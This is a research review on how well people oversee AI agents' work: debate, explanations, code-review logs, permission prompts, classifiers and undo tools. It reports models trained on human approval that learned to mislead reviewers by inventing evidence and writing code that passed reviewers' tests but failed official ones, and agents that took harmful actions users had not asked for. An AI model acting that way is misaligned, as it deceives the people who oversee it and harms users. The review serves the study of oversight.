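The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly improved at the tasks. In one of the question experiments, 58.5% of people's judgements were wrong after the model was trained, which is worse than chance.

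Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When answering questions, the trained models were better at inventing evidence, quoting selectively and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so people stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was also faulty and passed 58% of the official tests, but it often failed the first test a reviewer wrote.

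In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on human approval, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests for each problem. They chose these tests because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The result therefore shows what happens when a model trains against a weak check. If an agent trained to pass the shop's Chicago-only tests, the training would not reward it for preserving the leading zero in 02139.

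The models were small even for 2024, so the effect could be larger or smaller for current agents. But the flawed reward seems to have caused it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

This also helps explain why Kirchner and colleagues got a better result from training against an imperfect judge. They rewarded correctness as well as persuasiveness, and they kept retraining the judge on solutions written to fool it. When they rewarded persuasiveness alone, people's judgements didn't measurably improve, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot study.

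### Explanations and critiques

A team can give the reviewer an AI assistant instead of changing the work. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using explanations from ChatGPT. When the explanation was right, they judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 61% for people with no evidence. When it was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about the same time in both cases, which suggests that they weren't telling good explanations from bad ones. People who read retrieved passages instead of explanations did slightly worse when ChatGPT was right (79%), but they lost much less accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

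Agents' reports often contain both explanations and evidence. An agent that recommends a supplier can explain why the supplier's prices are low or attach the price list. The explanation may be quicker to read, but the reviewer can use the price list to catch a mistake in the explanation.

Later research found similar problems with step-by-step reasoning. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. If a step was missing, some readers assumed it was too obvious to mention and didn't ask whether it was true. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, concludes that it is hard to usefully help judges who can already see the output of an AI system they know is usually right.

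A critique might avoid some of these problems because it gives the reviewer possible faults to investigate instead of reasons to agree. But Wen and colleagues point out that few experiments on critiques and similar aids have used subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help them find mistakes that human judges missed during the AI's training. The critic can also be wrong, and in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, some AI judges tended to repeat a critic's objections without checking them. A critique of a program is safer if it names an input that should make the program fail, because the reviewer can test that input.

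### Debate

A debate gives the reviewer arguments for both sides. Carro and colleagues summarise the mixed results of earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, in experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate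 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which could be the false one. Their accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The advantage of debate is less certain than it appears from these figures. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. Two more groups read debates before a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Neither increase was significant on its own, but all three debate groups improved, so debate probably helps a little.

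After the debate, people still chose the false statement more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten if they had guessed at random. The debates were also about short factual statements, whereas someone judging an agent's work would have to check a longer trace, and the agent's answer might be wrong in many different ways.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers grouped people who had each read a debate and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident people. This was a new analysis of existing answers, so the result needs a separate test. Talking in groups after reading a debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A team with three reviewers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

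### Time, confidence and accuracy

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude. Researchers can measure it by counting the wrong outputs that people accept. Asking people how much they trust the system is a poor substitute for this count, as are review time and overall accuracy.

*HoT* (2025) tests a way of prompting a model to highlight the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers, with up to two minutes per answer. Some students saw answers with highlights, and others saw the same kind of answers without them.

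| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 s | 47 s |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but students who had them caught far fewer errors. The highlights seem to have made both right and wrong answers look more credible. Results varied a lot between students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

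Overall accuracy could hide this problem. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 answers right. At the rates in the table, reviewers with highlights would judge about 82 answers correctly, compared with 78 without them. They would raise about five fewer false alarms, but they would accept 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8. Leaving aside the 25 minutes saved, this trade is good only if a missed error does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, so few teams would accept it for payments or medical records.

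The effect on overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI system is right. If it is right less than about 75% of the time, the highlights would reduce overall accuracy. The same design could therefore look helpful in a trial with a good model and harmful in one with a poor model, even if reviewers behaved the same way. Reporting the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately avoids this problem.

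Review time is easy to measure, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The 41 seconds saved by the new interface for checking web agents may be a benefit, because the detection rate was the same with both displays, whereas the 15 seconds saved by highlights came with a lower detection rate. A time limit can also cause slow reviewers to miss errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met each of a list of requirements, and the website marked any requirements they hadn't finished as satisfied. Under this rule, a tool could raise the detection rate just by helping people finish the list.

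People are sometimes more accurate when they are more confident. In the debate experiments, they were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A team could use such ratings to decide which approvals need a second reviewer. But this would have failed with the new interface for web agents, where people were as confident about the wrong answers they accepted as about the right ones. After the AI received the training that Wen and colleagues studied, more people were completely certain that its wrong answers were right. A team would have to test whether reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy with its own agent and interface, and test again after changing either.

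In the second study of web agents, participants ranked the full trace last among the displays for overall preference, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first for that purpose.

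## Records of code review in projects and companies

Someone who volunteers to review unfamiliar code for an hour may behave differently from someone who approves colleagues' changes every day. Services such as GitHub automatically record everyday reviews, including when an author opens a pull request, who comments on it, whether a reviewer asks for changes, and when someone merges it. Researchers can use these logs to study far more reviews than any experiment could include. The logs are useful mainly for studying batch size, because they include the number of changed lines. They provide a little evidence about legibility and ease of verification, and hardly any about reversibility.

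### What a log can count

A code review log doesn't include the errors that nobody found. If a reviewer found three errors, the change may have contained three or ten, so researchers can't calculate a detection rate from the log alone. They therefore use other measures as proxies for reviewability, and each can rise for reasons unrelated to reviewability.

| Measure | How it could reflect poor reviewability | What else can raise it |
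|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to approval | The change is hard to understand | Busy reviewers, or an author who is slow to revise |
| Rounds of review | The reviewer needs several explanations | An author who replies quickly, which makes another round cheap |
| Comments per change | The reviewer is confused | More errors, stricter rules, or an AI reviewer that comments on everything |
| Revert rate | The reviewer missed errors | Better monitoring, a change of plan, or an easier way to undo things |

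Low values are ambiguous too. A short wait, one round and no comments can mean that the reviewer approved the change without reading it, or that the change was clear and correct and the reviewer read every line. A low revert rate can mean that nobody has noticed the errors yet, or that developers repair faults with new changes instead of undoing old ones. For example, if the online shop wrote a script to restore its missing zeros, the faulty migration would not count as reverted.

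### Older data on size and speed

The common advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which Cohen (2006) analysed in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in large changes than in small ones. Cohen's company, SmartBear, sold the review tool that the Cisco team used, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

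This evidence that reviewers miss more defects in large changes is weaker than it sounds. If reviewers found two defects in every change, whatever its size, they would find 20 per thousand lines in a 100-line change and 2 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. They may have missed more in the large changes, but those changes may also have had fewer defects per line, for example because they contained repetitive or generated code. SmartBear also says in its guidance that a review of the recommended size and speed should find 70% to 90% of the defects, but nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained.

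Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, had a better way to count missed errors. They used records from courses in which programmers reviewed, compiled and tested their own small programs, logging every defect they found at each stage. Defects found in testing were ones the review had missed. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in their code. But they were reviewing their own coursework, and the count leaves out any defects that testing also missed.

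A rate of 200 lines an hour is 18 seconds per line. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers read the small change at about this pace but read the 490-line change much faster and found a smaller share of its errors. Kemerer and Paulk's result therefore adds some support to the explanation that reviewers miss more in large changes because they rush.

*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) studied 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a change's author would consider a comment useful, based partly on whether the author then edited nearby code. The more files a change touched, the smaller the share of useful comments. This suggests that reviewers do worse on changes spread over many files, but the study's measure doesn't count the problems that no reviewer mentioned.

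The size of a change seems to matter less for how quickly it merges. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no relationship between a pull request's size and its time to merge in popular GitHub projects. This doesn't contradict the Cisco result, because a large change can merge quickly if nobody reads it closely. But a team shouldn't expect smaller changes alone to shorten the wait, particularly if most of the wait is for someone to become available.

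### What happened when companies adopted agents

The largest recent study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), follows companies instead of individual code changes. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data combine code changes with calendars, staff records, the use of AI tools, and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them as resolved.

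Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on companies having adopted agents at different times. Suppose one company adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a week to 130, while a similar company that hasn't adopted them goes from 100 to 105. The method attributes 25 of the 30 extra pull requests to agents. This is valid only if pull requests at the two companies would have grown similarly without agents. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

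The study has two versions with different figures. The version of 4 August covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes a summary of its review results. The update of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 developers and extends the data to August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's podcast episode on the study, *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same sample size as the update. The November results below come from Woodruff's (2026) blog post on the update, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

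| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes also nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%.

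Teams resolve a Jira issue once its code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work. The August estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but the November estimate is a rise of 13.7%. Newer agents, the extra months of data and the different set of firms could each explain the difference. The new estimate weakens the August finding that firms wrote more code without finishing measurably more work. In both versions, though, finished work grew much less than code did. In the November figures, firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request.

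Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They checked this because teams might have finished the same number of issues but made each one larger.

If pull requests arrive 35.7% more often and wait 56.1% longer for approval, then by Little's law the average number awaiting approval slightly more than doubles.

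Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern in separate data. AI tools greatly increased coding activity but had a much smaller effect on software releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total usage didn't rise. They explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort.

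An elasticity this low limits what faster coding can achieve. If AI and human effort carry equal weight in the standard production formula with this elasticity, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do their share of the work, and review is likely to be a large part of that share.

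### Why the reviews take longer

Reviews could take longer because there are more changes to review, because each change is larger, or because the drafts are worse. More reviewers would help with the first problem, and smaller pull requests would help with the second. The third would require better agents or more checking by authors before they submit.

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI makes coders more productive, which sends more drafts to reviewers, and it can also change the quality of those drafts. Reviewers have limited time, so if there are more drafts or each needs more correction, code accumulates at the review stage and finished output grows less than coding does.

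Larger pull requests don't seem to be the main cause in these firms. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that the average size of pull requests didn't change significantly. Jellyfish, which sells analytics software, itself found that pull requests written with AI help contained 18% more code, but this is compatible with a flat average. If 30% of a firm's pull requests were 18% larger, the average would rise by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect. Figures from another analytics vendor, Faros AI, are harder to reconcile with a flat average. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, they show pull requests growing by 154% and review time by 91%.

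If size isn't the cause, splitting agents' pull requests won't remove the delay. It could make the delay longer, since reviewers would have to start more reviews. Smaller changes might still help reviewers find errors, but the Jellyfish data can't show whether they do.

Volume is harder to separate from quality. Pipeline Mag concludes that the problem is the quality of the drafts, not their number, but acknowledges that Chen and Stratton didn't measure the two separately. The August figures leave the question open. If a reviewer looks at each pull request once, and again if they requested changes, a firm that started with 100 pull requests would go from 113 looks to 154, an increase of 36%. The rise in volume alone would have added 23%, and the rise in requested changes alone 11%. By this count, volume matters about twice as much as quality.

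But each look may also take longer. If the time per look grew by 35%, in line with the number of comments, quality alone would raise reviewers' work by about half and would matter more than volume. However, the number of comments is a doubtful measure of reviewers' time, because AI reviewers write some of them. According to a figure quoted by Slashdot, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments. If AI wrote almost none before firms adopted agents, and the 35% rise includes its comments, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request.

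The November version splits the delay into stages. According to Woodruff, a change waits 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then takes 58.5% longer. Higher volume easily explains the longer wait. It could also lengthen the measured review time if reviewers switch between several changes, because logs typically record when people comment and approve but not how long they read. The longer reviews are therefore some evidence of worse drafts, but not proof.

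Stricter standards may also explain longer reviews. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Only one senior colleague on the engineer's project could approve changes, and that colleague got to the engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this lengthens reviews even if the drafts are as good as before.

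The rise in change requests from 13% to 25% is just as ambiguous, because either worse drafts or more effective review could produce the same log. Suppose that before agents arrived, 26% of drafts were faulty and reviewers caught half of them. If half of the drafts were faulty afterward and reviewers still caught half of those, the share of drafts that were faulty and got through rose from 13% to 25%. If the drafts were as good as before and reviewers caught 96% of the faulty ones, that share fell to about 1%.

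Woodruff says reported bugs per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, which makes a large rise in missed errors less likely. But the paper has no data on outages, a bug report can arrive long after the change that caused it, and companies that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually careful.

Firms have responded by moving people into review. In the November version, the estimated labour spent fell by 22.7% for coding and rose by 43.4% for review. Hiring outsiders wouldn't help as quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. About 80% of the firms had AI review tools by March 2026, but they used them on only about a tenth of pull requests.

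Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the years to 2031. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These numbers depend on the model and assume that coding keeps improving for five more years, so they are best read as a measure of how much firms stand to gain from faster review. Woodruff points out that approving changes with less care would look the same on a dashboard as real gains in review speed.

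### Reviews of changes that agents wrote

Chen and Stratton compare firms, so their averages include changes that people wrote without any help. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) looked at agents' pull requests directly in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each about a particular block of changed code. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when they reviewed code by agents than when they reviewed code by people. If a typical conversation had two rounds, this would be about one extra round in every four conversations.

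The 11.8% difference is based on far fewer conversations than the full dataset contains. A person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, and another person's code in 116,874. An AI system was the reviewer in most of the rest. Zhong and colleagues also identified each author by the account that opened the pull request, so if a developer had an agent write the code and then submitted it from their own account, they counted it as human-written. The real difference between human and AI code could therefore be larger or smaller than 11.8%.

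Reviewers may request more rounds from an agent than from a colleague even when the code is no harder to check. An agent may answer a comment within minutes, whereas a colleague may take a day and resent a fourth request. An extra round also doesn't always bring progress. Conversations between people were followed by a related code change more often than those that involved an AI agent on either side.

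Comments by AI reviewers shouldn't count the same as comments by people. In the same data, authors adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Of the conversations that an AI reviewer started, between 85% and 87% ended after its first comment. A project that installs such a reviewer will have many more comments per change, but the increase doesn't show that anyone is examining the code more closely.

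The study covers only changes on which someone commented, so it leaves out changes that people merged without discussion. Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, also looked at those that did. According to the summary of their results in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, AI agents did much of the reviewing, and people were often steering the agent instead of judging its work independently. An instruction such as "now fix the failing test" appears in the log as a comment, even though the person who wrote it has not reviewed anything.

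*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests. Besides incorrect behaviour, reviewers often raised documentation, style, testing, security and the need to restructure code. A test suite would catch few of these problems, so reviewers still have a good deal to check when an agent's code passes every test.

### Changes to the instructions that agents follow

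Many projects keep a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with details such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A mistake in this file can affect everything an agent later does in the repository. In one project, the file included an instruction to use a version of the programming language Go that didn't yet exist.

The files are ordinary prose, so no test can determine whether a new sentence is true or necessary, and a reviewer has to judge it by reading. They are a useful case for work outside software, because a change to a company's expenses policy or a hospital's guidelines is hard to check for much the same reason.

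Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in popular projects. They report that 71.9% received no substantive review, meaning that no reviewer raised a concern about the instruction file's content, placement, naming or governance. Their detailed counts give a slightly higher figure of 72.4%:

| What reviewers did | Pull requests | Share |
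|---|---|---|
| Left no comment, apart from automatic notices | 721 | 25% |
| Commented only on other parts of the change | 949 | 33% |
| Responded to the instruction file but raised no concern | 408 | 14% |
| Raised at least one concern about the file | 792 | 28% |

The 72% of pull requests counted as having no substantive review may include some that a reviewer studied carefully, found correct and approved. The sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, even if it was an automatic notice, and adding the rest would raise the share. Many other changes also get no comments. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 64.7% of pull requests had none.

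The 949 cases in which reviewers commented only on other parts of the change are relevant to batch size. About 69% of the pull requests also changed other files (median four), most often code. A reviewer with only a few minutes may well read the code and skip a page of prose. Submitting the instruction file separately would at least require a separate decision about it, but the published figures don't show whether this leads to better reviews.

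The study also shows that a count of reviews can mislead readers about how thorough the reviews were. Reviewers raised a concern about the instruction file 27% of the time when only people reviewed a change, and 40% of the time when only AI systems did. But the AI reviewers concentrated on surface structure, while people more often asked whether the instructions were complete and correct.

Yang and colleagues then gave three AI review tools the full repositories and checked their reviews against 1,962 validated concerns from the original reviews. The tools, running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. Valid concerns that weren't on the list didn't count, and two human reviewers might not have raised many of the same concerns either. Still, a comment from an AI reviewer on such a file is not a good reason to skip the human review.

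### Who adopts agents, and what they use them for

Comparing reviews before and after a project adopts agents can badly mislead, because reviewing also changes for other reasons. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories. After their projects adopted agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so the changes alone don't show that agents made reviewers complacent.

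The clearest difference Awan attributes to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. A longer description can make a change easier to understand, but it takes longer to read, and its length doesn't show whether it includes what the reviewer needs to know.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and Stratton, who found slower reviews with more comments. The settings may explain the difference. Companies can reassign employees to review and require a senior engineer's approval, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers who can stop reviewing. A result from one setting may not hold in the other.

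Projects that adopt agents also differ from those that don't. A growing project may adopt agents because it already has more work than it can handle, and its reviews would have slowed down anyway. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) accounts for this by matching projects that adopted agents with similar ones that hadn't. Matching removes differences that appear in the records, but not unrecorded ones, such as a plan to rewrite the whole program next month. The paper dates adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request, which may be one developer's experiment months before the rest of the team starts using agents.

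Even within one project, people don't choose tasks for agents at random. Jellyfish reports that many companies use AI for lower-risk work, such as maintenance and old bug reports, and keep it away from important features. If agents' changes merge quickly and developers rarely revert them, this may be because the tasks were easy. Task choice can also make agents look worse, if developers give them tedious changes that touch many files. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same kinds of task, preferably assigned at random.

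Inattention is the hardest of these problems to detect, but some cases can be found in the logs. A reviewer normally can't have spent longer reading the submitted version than the time between submission and approval. If someone approves the shop's 1,500-line migration 20 minutes after the agent submits it, they read at least 4,500 lines an hour, more than 20 times the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective. Unless they had seen the code beforehand, they can't have read it carefully. A long delay doesn't show whether the review was careful, since the reviewer may have spent only five minutes on a change that waited three days for approval.

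## Records of approvals for single actions, and tools for undoing them

Someone who reviews a pull request makes one decision about finished work. Many agents also ask for permission before each action that could change something. Review can hardly be finer-grained or come in smaller batches, and records from deployed agents show how people respond to these requests. The alternative is to let the agent act and undo its mistakes afterward. Tests of undo tools provide direct evidence about reversibility.

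### How a permission prompt works

An agent acts through tool calls, which are the model's requests for an ordinary program to do something, such as save a file or run a command. The program can hold a call until a person responds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default required approval before every file write and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user sees the proposed command or edit and can approve it, reject it, or turn off further prompts of that kind.

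For the shop's migration, the prompt might show a command that runs migrate.py. The user can read the command in a second but won't see the numeric postcode column, which is inside the file. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a routine-looking helper command adds data to a file that controls remote logins.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions that each look reasonable. In another of their examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it, and posts the summary to a team chat. A person who approves these actions one at a time may never notice that the key has reached the chat.

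Adding context to the approval prompt could help. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends showing the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. But longer prompts take more time to read, and some users get hundreds of prompts a day.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

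The approval rate can't show whether users read what they approve. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, which is barely below the 100% of a user who approves everything without reading.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This fits the idea that people engage more with a larger, meaningful unit of work than with single commands. However, plans also contain choices that sensible people disagree about, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

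The approval rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some terminal commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers grouped Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work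 between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can't stop a command that has already run. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the article's publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

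### A test with a planted command

Anthropic also measured a detection rate directly, in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than the user checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected.

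Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers worked on code they didn't own and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own systems might catch more. The published results also don't include a false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company therefore advises against replacing careful human review of important infrastructure with the classifier.

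Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode share would be lower even if the agents did just as much harm.

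Automatic checks could reduce prompts to a number that people can read properly. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures don't show whether people catch more dangerous commands when they see fewer prompts, but there is some evidence on that question from medicine.

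### Alert fatigue in medicine

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an interaction with another drug or of a patient's allergy. The doctor can override the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are justified, so this range has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate.

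They then analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of about 326,000 drug alerts. They also received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one.

Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit. At this rate of decline, the number accepted peaks at about three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2 in the data. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, but the study compared different clinicians and couldn't establish that.

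About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats also went with a 10% lower chance of acceptance. But clinicians with more patients didn't accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. So people may learn to dismiss alerts that rarely contain new information, rather than simply getting used to alerts over time.

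Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. More recently, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites research in which UK nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10. That research relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

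Permission prompts may be even easier to ignore than drug alerts. A drug alert appears because a rule detects a possible problem. A traditional permission prompt appears because the action is of a certain type, such as a file write, so it gives the user very little reason to suspect that the particular action is wrong.

### Which actions people can undo

AWS recommends requiring approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions, so that people aren't prompted for every routine one. Someone then has to classify the actions by risk and reversibility.

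| Action | Usual class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Reversible, from a saved version | A colleague has since edited the same lines |
| Deleting an email | Reversible, if a program copied it first | Nobody made a copy |
| Adding an empty database table | Reversible | Someone has since stored data in it |
| Charging a customer | Reversible at a cost, with a refund | The charge has already overdrawn the customer's account |
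| Emailing a customer | Irreversible | The mail program hasn't sent it yet |
| Deleting a database | Irreversible without a backup | A backup exists |

*Can You Undo It?* sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes: 333 have no effect to undo, 31 are exactly restorable, 18 are reversible at a known cost, 39 are hard to recover from, and 115 (21%) are irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the paper's two authors rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the list. Most of the other ratings were more pessimistic than the list, partly because the two sets were based on different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change.

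Irreversible actions seem to be much rarer than irreversible tools. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents, and Claude judged only 0.8% irreversible. Irreversible tools can be more common than this because agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. At this rate, the shop's log of 600 actions would contain about five irreversible ones.

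However, Claude couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and the researchers couldn't check its classifications against the underlying data because of privacy rules. Also, nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. An agent that handles customer service may take far more irreversible actions, since much of its work is sending messages.

The class can also depend on details that a label omits. In tests for *Can You Undo It?*, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time. A tool that merged the versions kept the later edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line.

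### How an undo system works

Engineers have four main ways to limit the damage from an agent's mistakes:

- A snapshot saves the state of the files or database before the agent acts, so that someone can restore it.
- With staged execution, the agent works on a copy, and the system holds its outgoing messages until someone or something approves them.
- A compensating action offsets an effect that can't be erased, as a refund offsets a payment.
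- Damage limits restrict what the agent can reach. For example, it may read emails but not send them.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design that uses several of these. GoEX is a program that carries out an agent's actions so that people can judge the results instead of the proposed commands. The paper compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but acknowledges that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

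For a change to a database, GoEX can work like this:

1. A model writes the command that makes the change.
2. The model writes a second command to reverse it.
3. The model creates a tiny imitation of the database.
4. GoEX runs both commands on the imitation, in isolation, to see whether it returns to its original state.
5. GoEX runs the original command on the real database.
6. The user looks at the result and either keeps the change or undoes it.

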